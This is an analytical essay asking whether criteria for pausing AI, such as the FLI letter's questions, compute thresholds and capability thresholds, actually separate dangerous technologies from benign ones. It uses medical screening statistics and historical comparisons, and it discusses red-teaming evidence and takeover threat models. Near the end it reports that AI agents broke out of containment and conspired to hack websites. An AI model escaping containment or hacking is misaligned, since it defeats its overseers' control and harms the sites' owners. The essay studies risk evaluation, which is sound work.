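# Do the Criteria for Pausing AI Distinguish Dangerous Technologies from Benign Ones?

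## How can we tell whether a danger test works?

Proposals to pause or restrict AI development usually rest on a criterion, which may be a question, a threshold or a list of traits. Meeting the criterion is supposed to trigger a pause, a ban or extra safeguards. The criterion sorts technologies or individual AI models into dangerous and benign ones, much as a medical screening test sorts patients into those who probably have a disease and those who probably don't. Medicine has an established method for evaluating screening tests, and most of it also applies to AI criteria.

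A criterion flags a technology when it classes it as dangerous. A criterion that flagged every new technology would never miss a dangerous one. It would flag asbestos, leaded petrol and nuclear weapons, but also the zip fastener. Since the verdict would always be the same, we would learn nothing about a technology from it. A criterion can seem sensible and still flag almost everything, and anyone who checks only whether it would have caught the known disasters will give it a perfect score.

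Four kinds of criterion dominate the debate about AI. General questions are about whether people should accept some outcome at all. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, posed four of these, including "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?", and called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. A compute threshold limits the number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP); the European Union's AI Act set one at 10<sup>25</sup>. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to guide someone through acquiring a biological weapon, at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. A list of forbidden traits bans any system that has them. US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose such a list in *The Ban Artificial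 Superintelligence Act*, their summary of a bill from September 2026, which would outlaw AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

### Counting the errors

To test a criterion, we need a reference set, which is a list of cases already known to be dangerous or harmless. Applying the criterion to each case gives one of four results: a dangerous case flagged, a dangerous case missed, a harmless case flagged, or a harmless case cleared.

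| | Dangerous | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | *a* | *b* (false positives) |
| **Not flagged** | *c* (false negatives) | *d* |

*Graphical presentation of diagnostic information* (Whiting, Sterne and colleagues, 2008) gives the standard medical formulas, which can be applied here by replacing "diseased" with "dangerous". Sensitivity is *a*/(*a* + *c*), the share of dangerous cases that the criterion flags. Specificity is *d*/(*b* + *d*), the share of benign cases that it leaves alone. Sensitivity uses only the dangerous cases and specificity only the benign ones, so neither changes if the reference set holds more benign cases. Policymakers usually want to know the positive predictive value, *a*/(*a* + *b*), which is the share of flagged cases that are dangerous. Unlike the other two measures, it depends on the base rate, the share of dangerous cases among everything screened.

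Whiting and colleagues use a study of a blood marker for pancreatic cancer as an example. The test was positive in 68 of 90 patients with the cancer (a sensitivity of 76%) and negative in 46 of 51 without it (a specificity of 90%).

The likelihood ratio puts sensitivity and specificity together. For a flag, it is the chance of a flag in a dangerous case divided by the chance of a flag in a benign one:

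$$LR_+ = \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{1-\text{specificity}}$$

The cancer marker's ratio comes to about 7.7. What makes this number useful is a short derivation from Bayes' theorem, the eighteenth-century rule that Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh (2019), in *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation*, take as their own starting point. Write *D* for dangerous, *B* for benign and *F* for a flag. The theorem gives

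$$P(D|F)=\frac{P(F|D)\,P(D)}{P(F)}, \qquad P(B|F)=\frac{P(F|B)\,P(B)}{P(F)}.$$

Divide the left equation by the right one. The awkward term *P*(*F*), the overall chance of a flag, cancels:

$$\frac{P(D|F)}{P(B|F)}=\frac{P(D)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(F|D)}{P(F|B)}.$$

The odds of danger after a flag equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio. If no flag appears, the same calculation works with the ratio (1 − sensitivity)/specificity.

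Suppose that 10 of 1,000 technologies are dangerous. This figure is invented, since nobody knows the real one. A criterion with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 9 of the 10 dangerous technologies, but it also flags 99 of the 990 benign ones. Only 9 of the 108 flagged technologies, or about 8%, are therefore dangerous. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 99 by the likelihood ratio, 0.9/0.1 = 9, is a faster way to get the same result: odds of 9 to 99, or one chance in twelve. Of the 892 technologies that are not flagged, 1 is dangerous.

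So a fairly accurate criterion's flags are wrong eleven times out of twelve, because so few of the technologies are dangerous. If 100 of the 1,000 were dangerous, the same criterion would raise the odds from 1:9 to 1:1, and half its flags would be right. Two people who agree about a criterion's accuracy can therefore disagree about how likely a flag is to be right if they assume different base rates. On the rough scale in *Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies*, a medical tutorial, a likelihood ratio between 5 and 10 is a moderate increase in likelihood, and one above 10 is large and often conclusive. With 10 dangers in 1,000, though, a criterion would need a ratio of 99 for half its flags to be right. At 90% sensitivity, that means flagging only 9 of the 990 benign technologies.

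Whiting and colleagues cite research in which doctors overestimate how much a positive test result raises the probability of disease, and do so more as the disease gets rarer. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, a 2021 study, calculated the likelihood ratios implied by clinicians' estimates. The median for a positive exercise stress test, as a sign of restricted blood flow to the heart, was 21, while the evidence supports a ratio between 2.0 and 2.7. There is no obvious reason to expect better intuitions about technologies, where dangerous cases may also be rare and feedback is much slower.

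The criterion that flags everything has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1/1 = 1, so the odds of danger remain 1 to 99 after a flag. A criterion that flags 30% of technologies at random also has a ratio of 1, because it flags 30% of the dangerous ones and 30% of the benign ones.

Something close to the first case has happened in AI safety testing. R-Judge is a benchmark (a standard set of test items with a scoring rule) in which a language model reads records of AI agents at work and judges whether each one is unsafe. Its main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that answering "unsafe" every time scores 2π/(1 + π), where π is the share of unsafe records. In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so this strategy scores 0.690.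 Five of the 21 models they scored did worse, even though those five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

Their results also let one compute likelihood ratios. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, labelled only 4% of the benign records as benign and flagged practically all the others, along with the unsafe ones, as unsafe. Its likelihood ratio is about 1.04. OpenAI's o3-mini labelled 97% of the benign records as benign and flagged somewhat more than half of the unsafe ones, for a ratio of roughly 18. The two models have nearly the same F1 score, around 0.70. Their balanced accuracy, the plain average of sensitivity and specificity, differs clearly (0.52 against 0.76), and the constant "unsafe" policy scores 0.5 on this measure, as it should.

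Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same rule to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke an AI model into harmful output. Developers tend to report how often the attacks succeed. Kaur argues that we also need to know how often the same attacks would succeed against a model of acceptable risk. If they succeed 90% of the time against unsafe and acceptable models alike, neither a success nor a failure is evidence about whether a model is unsafe. If the rates are 90% for unsafe models and 10% for acceptable ones, a single failed attack campaign cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If they are 90% and 85%, five independent failed campaigns together cut the odds by a factor of only about 7.6, less than the single campaign did.

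### Moving the cut-off

Few criteria are yes-or-no by nature. In the studies of single tests that Whiting and colleagues reviewed, every test gave a continuous or graded result, and the verdict depended on where somebody set the cut-off. Compute thresholds are explicit cut-offs, and an American executive order of 2023 set one at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times higher than the European one. General questions have an implicit cut-off, because each reader decides how much propaganda or job loss is enough to answer "no, we should not".

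To see what moving the line does, give each of the 1,000 technologies a danger score. Let the scores of the benign ones form a bell curve, and let those of the dangerous ones form a second bell curve of the same width, further to the right, at just the distance that allows a cut-off with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Sliding the cut-off along gives these results:

| Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | Dangerous flagged (of 10) | Benign flagged (of 990) | Likelihood ratio | Flags that are right |
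|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: flag all | 100% | 0% | 10 | 990 | 1 | 1% |
| Low | 99% | 59% | about 10 | about 400 | 2.4 | 2.4% |
| Middle | 90% | 90% | 9 | 99 | 9 | 8% |
| High | 50% | 99.5% | 5 | about 5 | 96 | about 50% |

Catching the last dangerous technology adds about 300 false positives. If half of the flagged technologies are to be dangerous, the test has to miss half of the dangerous ones. The best row depends on how bad each kind of error is, which the table doesn't measure.

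A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a test's sensitivity against its false-positive rate (1 − specificity) at every possible cut-off. The likelihood ratio of a flag is the slope of the straight line from the bottom left corner to the point for the chosen cut-off. A good test's curve bends towards the top left. A test with no information gives a straight diagonal from bottom left to top right, and a criterion that flags everything sits at the diagonal's upper end. The area under the curve summarises performance across all cut-offs. It is 1 for a perfect test, 0.5 for the diagonal, and about 0.96 for the invented scores above.

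The curve separates a criterion's strictness from its ability to tell dangerous technologies from benign ones, two things that arguments about precaution easily confuse. Making a criterion stricter or more lenient moves it along its curve but doesn't change how well it discriminates. Only a better measurement raises the curve. If a criterion lies on the diagonal, changing the cut-off changes how many technologies get flagged, but the flagged ones are still no more likely to be dangerous than the rest.

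### Validity and reliability

The measures so far all concern discriminative validity, a criterion's ability to give different results for cases that differ in danger. The term comes from psychology and medicine. *A systematic review and meta analysis of measurement properties*, a 2024 review of a muscle measurement for back pain, describes it as telling apart "predictably different individuals or groups" and checks it by comparing people with and without back pain. Many researchers call it "known-groups" validity.

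The similarly named discriminant validity is about whether a measure tracks the trait it should, rather than another trait that tends to come along with it. Even specialists mix the two up. *Evaluation of psychometric properties of patient-reported outcome measures*, a 2022 review of narcolepsy questionnaires, uses "discriminant" and "known-group" validity as synonyms. *Psychometric properties of patient-reported outcome measures for health-related quality of life*, a 2026 review of questionnaires for a blood cancer, deliberately keeps them apart.

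A criterion can separate known dangerous models from known harmless ones without measuring danger. Suppose that every AI model known to be dangerous is also highly capable, and every model known to be harmless is weak. An ordinary exam in mathematics and general knowledge would then separate the two groups perfectly, giving it excellent discriminative validity on that reference set. But it would still be a test of ability, so it would flag the next model that was highly capable but harmless. It could also miss dangerous models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that a system trained on certain kinds of data might be dangerous in one area while scoring poorly on general benchmarks.

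*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether benchmarks measure what they are meant to by running 53 models on 56 of them. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank the models in much the same order, and benchmarks for different things should agree less. BBQ, a well-known test of social bias, failed this check when scored by accuracy, because its ranking of the models was closer to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. This may be because a model can get BBQ's questions wrong through either prejudice or poor reasoning. For example, one question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the passage gives no way to know. Other benchmarks did better. Those for refusing harmful requests were clearly distinct from those for refusing too much, and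 models that did well on one kind tended to do badly on the other. Researchers had designed the over-refusal benchmarks to catch what the harmful-request benchmarks could not.

Some reviewers of AI evaluations now demand this check. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) has a scoring rubric in which a sound study must distinguish its target from similar traits, for example strategic deception from sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

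A criterion is reliable if different people who apply it to the same case reach the same verdict, and so does one person on different days. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asks for thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would agree on whether a model has crossed them. Reliability matters because, when evaluators disagree, the verdict depends on who applies the criterion. But it does not guarantee that the criterion identifies danger, since a criterion that flags every technology is also perfectly reliable.

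In AI policy, measures that are closer to danger tend to be less reliable. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) compare three measures in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Developers can easily measure training compute and forecast it before training starts, but the paper calls it "a very imperfect proxy for risk". Capabilities are a better proxy but harder to measure. Risk itself, the likelihood and severity of harm, is what people care about, but estimates of it are still highly unreliable. They recommend using compute as a first filter, capability thresholds as the main trigger for safeguards, and risk estimates to help set the capability thresholds. This sequence is sensible, and doctors similarly tend to follow a simple screening test with a more exact one before they operate.

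### Where technologies differ from patients

A danger criterion is much harder to evaluate than a blood test. A hospital can evaluate a blood test by recruiting a few hundred patients and finding out by other means who is ill.

First, there are very few cases. Sensitivity depends only on the dangerous cases. If the reference set has ten of them and the criterion flags nine, the estimated sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. The criterion in the worked example might therefore be excellent, or it might miss almost half of all dangers. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) met the same shortage when it set out to derive common numerical limits for the risks that AI companies describe in their safety policies. For biological misuse, it found too little evidence to support any number.

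Labelling technologies as dangerous or benign is also a problem. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of a safety benchmark, starts from a strict theory of measurement under which a test can be valid only if the thing it measures exists. "Dangerousness" may not exist as a single property that asbestos, nuclear weapons and social media have in different amounts, because they do harm in such different ways (steadily, in one conceivable war, or by routes that researchers still dispute). A criterion's score therefore depends on who labels the technologies. If it flags nuclear power, a grader who considers nuclear power dangerous will count a hit, while one who considers it benign will count a false positive, which lowers the criterion's specificity even though the criterion hasn't changed. Medicine has similar problems. *Five Decades of Infusion Testing in Idiopathic Normal-Pressure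 Hydrocephalus*, a 2026 review of a test for a build-up of fluid in the brain, describes the test's result in its subtitle as a biomarker "in search of a gold standard".

Even with an agreed label, harm depends on what people do with a technology. Koessler and colleagues give the example of an AI model that helps scientists develop medicines and could help terrorists develop toxins. The damage depends on how many malicious people there are, how skilled and willing they are, and how well society has prepared. They also warn that developers who consider only whether a capability could lead to disaster, and not how likely that is, can set thresholds that are too strict, which in screening terms means low specificity. Safeguards also make it harder to judge a test's accuracy. If a flag leads to precautions that work, no harm occurs, and the case later looks like a false positive.

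The hardest problem is that nobody can wait to observe the worst outcomes. Kaur's calculations show how quickly tests become less informative as harms get rarer. AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 prompts. If a model does something harmful once in 100 prompts, a test of that size has only about a 0.5% chance of a clean result, so a clean result is real evidence of safety. If the model does so once in 100,000 prompts, the chance of a clean result is 99.5%, and getting it below 5% would take about 300,000 independent prompts. Kaur concludes that for even rarer harms, no benchmark of feasible size can certify safety, so the case for safety has to rest on other kinds of evidence.

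To estimate sensitivity, testers also need what Kaur calls a positive control, here a model that definitely has the dangerous capability, so that they can see how often their procedure finds it. Developers can build such models for some capabilities. Kaur adds that the false-positive rate is harder to estimate, because it requires a model that everyone accepts as safe. There is no positive control for the loss of control of a civilisation, and no one would want to make one. Anyone grading a criterion for that kind of danger has to use cases from smaller, better understood harms and hope that its accuracy carries over. Medical research gives some reason to doubt that it will. Whiting and colleagues reviewed studies of brain scans as a test for multiple sclerosis and found that those with the wrong mix of patients grossly overestimated both sensitivity and specificity. A criterion graded on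 extreme cases such as nuclear weapons and zip fasteners could likewise seem more accurate than it would be on next year's AI models, most of which will fall somewhere in between.

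## Would the case for pausing AI have stopped earlier technologies too?

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if they wouldn't. By early May more than 27,000 people had signed it, including Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The leading laboratories carried on, and GPT-4 is now several generations old, but people still use the letter's reasoning. Three years later Senator Sanders quoted all four of the letter's questions in the findings of his U.S. Senate bill to halt the construction of AI data centres, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

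The letter's four questions are whether people should let machines flood their information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might eventually replace humans, and risk losing control of civilisation. Almost everyone would answer no to all four. This makes the questions rhetorically effective, but the answers are about outcomes, not about any technology. They bear on AI only if training models beyond GPT-4 could bring about those outcomes, a premise the letter leaves mostly unargued. To use the questions as a criterion, we have to turn each one into a factual question, such as "Could this technology flood our information channels with propaganda?", and ask it about other technologies too.

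The letter also limits the pause to AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4". The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggests using the amount of training computation as a proxy for power. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) defined the threshold in more detail as more than 10<sup>12</sup> parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of training, or capabilities that developers expect to exceed GPT-4's. These criteria distinguish AI models from one another but can't be applied to a printing press, which has no parameters, so any comparison with earlier technologies has to use the reasons for the pause.

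### Aaronson's four questions

Scott Aaronson, in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, made that comparison soon after the letter came out. He is a theoretical computer scientist who was then spending a year at OpenAI working on the foundations of AI safety. He had no quarrel with extreme caution about AI, and he allowed that it might one day need safeguards like those for nuclear weapons. But he had four questions for the signatories:

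1. Would their rationale have applied to basically any new technology, such as the printing press, radio, aeroplanes or the Internet?
2. Why six months, and not six weeks or six years?
3. When would anyone know that it was safe to resume? Why wouldn't the precautionary principle (roughly, that people should guard against a harm before anyone has proved it) go on applying for ever?
4. Had they until recently been ridiculing GPT as unimpressive, and if so, how could it now threaten humanity's existence?

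The fourth question is about the consistency of the signatories, some of whom had been scornful of language models. It has no bearing on whether their criterion works. On the second, a friend who had signed told Aaronson that GPT-4 had made academics' papers on the safety of ChatGPT obsolete within months, and that the academics wanted time to finish the next batch. The first and third questions concern the criterion itself. The first is whether it would have cleared any past technology, and the third is whether it could ever clear AI.

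Aaronson also said that one major human tragedy caused by a generative AI model might be enough to persuade him to support a pause. Such a rule would produce very few false positives, because it applies only after the harm has happened. For the same reason, it is no use against a disaster from which people couldn't recover.

### An argument that proves too much

Aaronson's first question uses an old form of argument. In the eleventh century, Anselm of Canterbury argued that God must exist because the greatest being we can conceive of would be less great if it didn't exist. The monk Gaunilo replied that the same reasoning would prove that a perfect island exists. He didn't need to find the faulty step, because if the reasoning leads to a false conclusion about islands, something in it is wrong and it can't support the conclusion about God either.

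The argument that Aaronson attributes to the signatories can be set out in the same way:

1. People should pause any technology whose effects nobody yet knows and which bad people will probably misuse.
2. AI is such a technology.
3. So people should pause AI.

The printing press fitted the description in the 1450s. If pausing it would have been a mistake, the first premise is false, and the argument is valid but unsound. The conclusion might still be true, but it would need a different argument.

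One of several replies open to someone who wants a pause is that pausing the printing press would not have been a mistake. Aaronson wrote that he would be less confused if people said openly that governments should have paused improvements to the press to avert Europe's wars of religion, and the scaling of radio transmitters to prevent the rise of Hitler. One of his readers, Alexis Hunt, came fairly close in the comments. Hunt would pause a technology for perhaps 18 months whenever it raises problems that people can already identify, such as copyright or defamation, so that the law can catch up, and says this logic applies to any technology. The position is consistent, but it is no longer a test for danger, because it would give regulators time to deal with every disruptive technology without trying to tell the dangerous ones from the rest.

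A defender can also point out that some of the earlier technologies deserved to be flagged. A footnote in the letter lists things that society has already paused: human cloning, changes to the human germline (the DNA that children inherit), gain-of-function research (which can make viruses more dangerous), and eugenics. Flagging these as well as AI doesn't count against a criterion, because the objection depends on examples of benign technologies that were flagged.

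The objection also needs more than one example, unless the criterion is supposed to be infallible. A single counterexample refutes the rule "people should always pause technologies like this", but a screening test is expected to flag some harmless technologies. The invented test in the previous section had a specificity of 90% and still flagged 99 of 990 harmless technologies. The printing press could have been one of those 99 without lowering the test's specificity. A long run of harmless technologies, all flagged for the same reason, would discredit the test.

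The most promising way to repair the argument is to add a condition to its first premise that AI meets and the printing press doesn't. The condition has to be relevant to danger, since "runs on graphics chips" also separates the two. In *This time is always different*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that most of the huge changes of recent centuries were unprecedented in some respect, and that most people who feared a change had welcomed earlier ones. So the fact that AI is new in some way is weak evidence that it is dangerous. Hanson wants concrete reasons to expect AI to turn out unusually badly compared with earlier changes, and he doesn't find them in the usual list (more intelligence, faster change, lost jobs, a design that owes nothing to DNA).

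### To us as we are to orangutans

Aaronson thought that one group, the followers of Eliezer Yudkowsky, could answer all four of his questions. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had responded to the letter by calling for a complete shutdown of AI scaling. According to Aaronson, Yudkowsky's followers think AI differs from every earlier technology because it could become to us as we are to orangutans. They consider a six-month pause much too short, but better than nothing. They think scaling will be safe when people understand AI systems well enough to explain mathematically why the systems won't do anything bad. And they find GPT-4 frightening because it is extremely impressive.

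The comparison with orangutans doesn't assume that anyone is malicious. Orangutans' survival depends largely on human decisions about forests, in which they have no say, because humans are better at planning, organising and making things. Ralston (2026) makes the same point about chimpanzees in *Stop!*, a November plea to AI developers, arguing that nobody fears a chimpanzee takeover and that we would be foolish to put ourselves in the chimpanzees' position. The criterion is roughly "Could it outmatch us in the general abilities that let humans run the planet?" A printing press, a radio transmitter or an aeroplane couldn't. The criterion therefore distinguishes between technologies, which is the minimum it has to do.

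"Bad people may misuse it" doesn't meet that minimum, because nearly every useful technology can be misused. Even if the description fit every dangerous technology and only 95% of benign ones, its likelihood ratio would be 1/0.95, or about 1.05. If 1% of technologies are dangerous, learning that bad people may misuse one of them would raise the probability that it is dangerous from 1% to 1.05%.

Misuse could still be a good criterion if someone measured how much of it a technology allows, meaning how much damage one person can do with it, at what cost and against what defences. Nuclear weapons and printing presses differ enormously on this measure. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, take a step towards such a measure in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025),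 which proposes a halt that might last decades. They say society can't simply build defences against AI, as it does for most dangerous technologies, because AI will probably lead to some weapons that are cheap to use and infeasibly hard to defend against.

Even so, their main reason for a halt is the prospect of AI systems capable enough to disempower humans permanently. They think humanity could probably survive misuse, mass unemployment and war. They also accept the principle behind Aaronson's objection. "Bans are not usually the best way to address dangerous technologies," they write, but they defend this one because they consider superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task) "uniquely dangerous".

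*AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes that last step. It argues that the answer depends on who "us" refers to. Farming let other people outnumber and displace hunter-gatherer tribes, and whole cultures disappeared. If "us" means one's own people and way of life, farming meets the orangutan criterion. The essay adds that humanity may one day look like one tribe among several, with AI systems as another, and that losing the human species would then not mean losing everything that matters. But this concedes most of what the criterion is supposed to detect. The disagreement is over how bad it would be for AI to displace humans, and most people who want a pause would see an outcome as bad as what happened to the hunter-gatherers as a reason for one. The essay's other argument is harder to dismiss. If AI comes to drive most economic growth,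 pausing it would be like pausing electricity in 1880 and would hold up most other technologies too.

### Five technologies and five questions

The grid below applies the letter's four questions and the orangutan question to five technologies. The verdicts are the author's own and rest only on what well-informed people could have known when each technology appeared. They also account for foreseeable improvements, because the fears in the letter extended to GPT-4's successors. "Yes" means the outcome was plausible on the question's literal wording. "Loosely" means a yes requires stretching the words.

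| Could it… | Printing press, 1450s | Broadcast radio, 1920 | CFC refrigerants, 1930 | Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Frontier AI, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| flood information channels with propaganda? | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| automate away all the jobs? | Loosely (copyists) | Loosely (musicians) | Loosely (ice deliverers) | No | Yes |
| create minds that might replace us? | No | No | No | No | Yes |
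| cost us control of our civilisation? | Loosely (the Church's control of doctrine) | Loosely (governments' control of news) | No | Yes | Yes |
| outmatch us? | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Anyone who watched an early printing press at work could see that it would copy a false text as fast as a true one. In 1920, people had just lived through a world war full of government propaganda. CFCs came onto the market as a safe replacement for poisonous or flammable refrigerants, and chemists didn't discover the threat to the ozone layer until 1974. Some of the scientists who worked on the nuclear bomb warned of an arms race before the first test.

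To test the letter's questions, we can count CFCs and nuclear weapons as dangerous and the press and radio as benign, leaving out AI because its danger is in dispute. If one literal "yes" is enough to flag a technology, the questions flag nuclear weapons, the press and radio, but miss CFCs. Sensitivity is 1/2 and specificity is 0/2, so the likelihood ratio is 0.5, and a flag, taken at face value, should make us *less* worried. If a loose "yes" is also enough, the questions flag all four technologies and the ratio is 1, as it is for any criterion that flags everything. CFCs are then correctly flagged, but because refrigerators would put ice deliverers out of work, which has nothing to do with the harm CFCs cause.

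A ratio computed from four cases is unreliable and very easy to manipulate. Adding 18 harmless inventions such as the zip fastener, which none of the questions would flag on a literal reading, raises specificity from 0% to 90% and the likelihood ratio from 0.5 to 5, even though the criterion is unchanged. Blaming the printing press for the wars of religion and radio for Hitler would reclassify both as dangerous, leaving no benign technologies in the original list with which to measure specificity. Anyone who uses a historical list to prove that a criterion works or fails should explain how they chose the list.

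The results for each question are more informative than the totals. The propaganda question does worst, flagging both of the benign technologies and neither of the dangerous ones. The jobs question is useless because it flags nothing before AI if read literally, and almost any labour-saving machine if read loosely. The loss-of-control question does best, flagging only nuclear weapons. But that result depends on how strictly the question is read. A strict reader could fairly answer "no" for nuclear weapons, since a nuclear war would destroy a civilisation without anyone else taking control of it.

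The third row gives the same verdicts as the fifth because "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" is the orangutan criterion in different words. So the letter did contain a question that separates AI from the printing press, but it listed that question with two that don't and didn't indicate which one its case depended on. Aaronson's objection works against the propaganda question, and against the jobs question if one reads it loosely, but not against the question about nonhuman minds.

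But separating AI from everything else is different from separating dangerous technologies from benign ones. The outmatching question flags none of the four past technologies, so its sensitivity is 0/2 and its specificity is 2/2. The likelihood ratio for a flag is 0/0, which is undefined. The ratio for a technology it does *not* flag is (1 − 0)/1 = 1, so a "no" gives no reassurance, as nuclear weapons show.

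A defender will object that the question was never meant to detect bombs or ozone damage. If "dangerous" means only "liable to take over from humanity as a more capable rival", all four past technologies are benign and the question correctly clears them, as it would clear thousands more. But that leaves no dangerous cases, so we still can't estimate the question's sensitivity or calculate a flag's likelihood ratio. The high specificity is weak evidence for the question, since any question about minds will clear objects that have none. A harder test would use things that come close to meeting the criterion and are known to be harmless.

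One of Aaronson's commenters suggested designer babies, meaning people bred to far exceed everyone else's abilities, as the best comparison. They would arguably meet the criterion, but the letter's footnote lists germline modification among the technologies that society has stopped, so we have no outcome to check the verdict against. A commenter under Hanson's post pointed to cases in nature, where many species have died out after closely related ones outcompeted them for the same niche. Those competitors evolved to look after themselves, however, whereas developers train AI systems on human writing to do what people ask. Hanson relies on that difference when he calls AI systems our descendants, made in our image and inheriting our values. The analogy therefore depends on whether training gives an AI system lasting goodwill towards people, which we can't learn by comparing older inventions.

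The case for the orangutan criterion therefore has to come from theory and from evidence about AI systems themselves. In 2023 Aaronson found the theory incomplete. He could imagine the next training run leading to everyone's death, but he could just as easily imagine AI saving the world from human stupidity, and he didn't see why the first should be vastly more likely. By September of this year he had largely changed his mind. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge facing civilisation in our lifetimes, and that he himself had been wrong. He was persuaded by two developments that, as he remembers it, sceptical computer scientists in 2006 would have accepted as signs that it was time to panic: AI agents had broken out of containment and conspired to hack websites, and AI had solved some of the most famous open problems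 in mathematics. A list of signs recalled twenty years later is weaker evidence than one written down at the time, but it is at least evidence about AI. It doesn't fix the misuse argument, which still applies equally well to the printing press.

### How would a pause end?

The harm done by a false positive depends on how long the pause lasts. Delaying the printing press by six months would have done little harm, but delaying it permanently would have been a catastrophe. So Aaronson's third question, about when scaling could resume, matters as much as his first. A condition for resuming is also a criterion, since it has to clear safe systems. If no system could ever satisfy it, its specificity is zero and the pause is in effect a permanent ban.

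The letter called for a pause of at least six months, during which laboratories would write safety protocols to make their systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The Future of Life Institute admitted in its FAQs that the necessary work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". *Pause For Thought*, the blogger Scott Alexander's account of a debate held later in 2023, records that the organisers couldn't find a participant to argue for a six-month pause, although many had signed the letter. One reason was that companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. Another was that computer chips would keep improving during the pause, so progress might jump when it resumed.

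A date is the only condition for ending a pause that is sure to be met. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). That date has to be a guess about how long it will take to learn how to build such a system safely, and it may arrive before anyone knows how.

Legislators prefer conditions that they can fulfil themselves. Under Sanders's data centre bill, construction could resume once Congress had passed laws that, among many other things, provide for federal approval of AI products before release, prevent AI from displacing workers, share the industry's wealth and keep data centres from raising electricity bills. One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly. The pause in the later bill from Sanders and Casar would last until a new federal regulator is running and has set its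 rules. Congress could meet such conditions within a year without anyone learning more about how to control AI, although the new regulator would then need its own test for danger.

Agreement among experts is harder to obtain. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute followed its letter with the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which more than 71,000 people have signed. It calls for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and controllably, along with "strong public buy-in". A survey could measure both, but only if somebody decided in advance who counts as a scientist and how many of them make a consensus. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms humans at every task. The statement doesn't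 specify how low that share would have to be, so supporters and opponents of a pause could interpret the same survey differently.

Scher and colleagues ask for evidence as well as agreement. Their possible conditions include a research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems (getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend), strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. A field could build up such a record, but it would do so on systems weaker than the ones in question. In the same paper, they argue that the hardest problems are likely to appear only at levels of ability where humanity couldn't recover from a failure. Relying on a long record with safe systems would then mean extrapolating where, by their own account, extrapolation is least reliable. Hanson similarly objects that people wouldn't learn much during a pause,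 because most of what they know about AI comes from experience with it. PauseAI answers in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* that a regulator could approve selected larger training runs where it can assure their safety. That would help, but the regulator would need to be able to identify those runs.

The strictest condition for ending a pause is proof. PauseAI would end the pause when "building provably safe AI becomes possible", which is close to the answer that Aaronson credited to Yudkowsky's camp. AI systems now prove difficult theorems, and computers check the proofs, so finding a proof may be less of an obstacle than it looked in 2023. But someone still has to state the theorem, and "This system will not do anything bad" is not yet a mathematical statement. Turning it into one means defining "bad" for a system that acts among people in an open-ended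 world. PauseAI concedes that the alignment problem may be unsolvable, and says that in that case nobody should ever train such systems. Its answer to Aaronson's third question is therefore that the principle might apply forever.

History is less discouraging than Hanson suggests. He says he knows of no committee that had the power to hold up a big change until it seemed good, and then let it through; such bodies have "typically just blocked change indefinitely". When a reader asked for an example, Hanson named nuclear energy. Another reader listed several hundred operating reactors, and Hanson replied that the potential had been vastly larger. Drug regulators look like a counterexample, since they hold back every new medicine until they have seen trials and then approve many of them. Another is the Future of Life Institute's favourite precedent, the pause on some experiments with recombinant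 DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms). Biologists halted these experiments in the 1970s, met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to agree on safety rules, and then resumed work. In both cases, though, researchers could test the danger on a small scale and survive a mistake.

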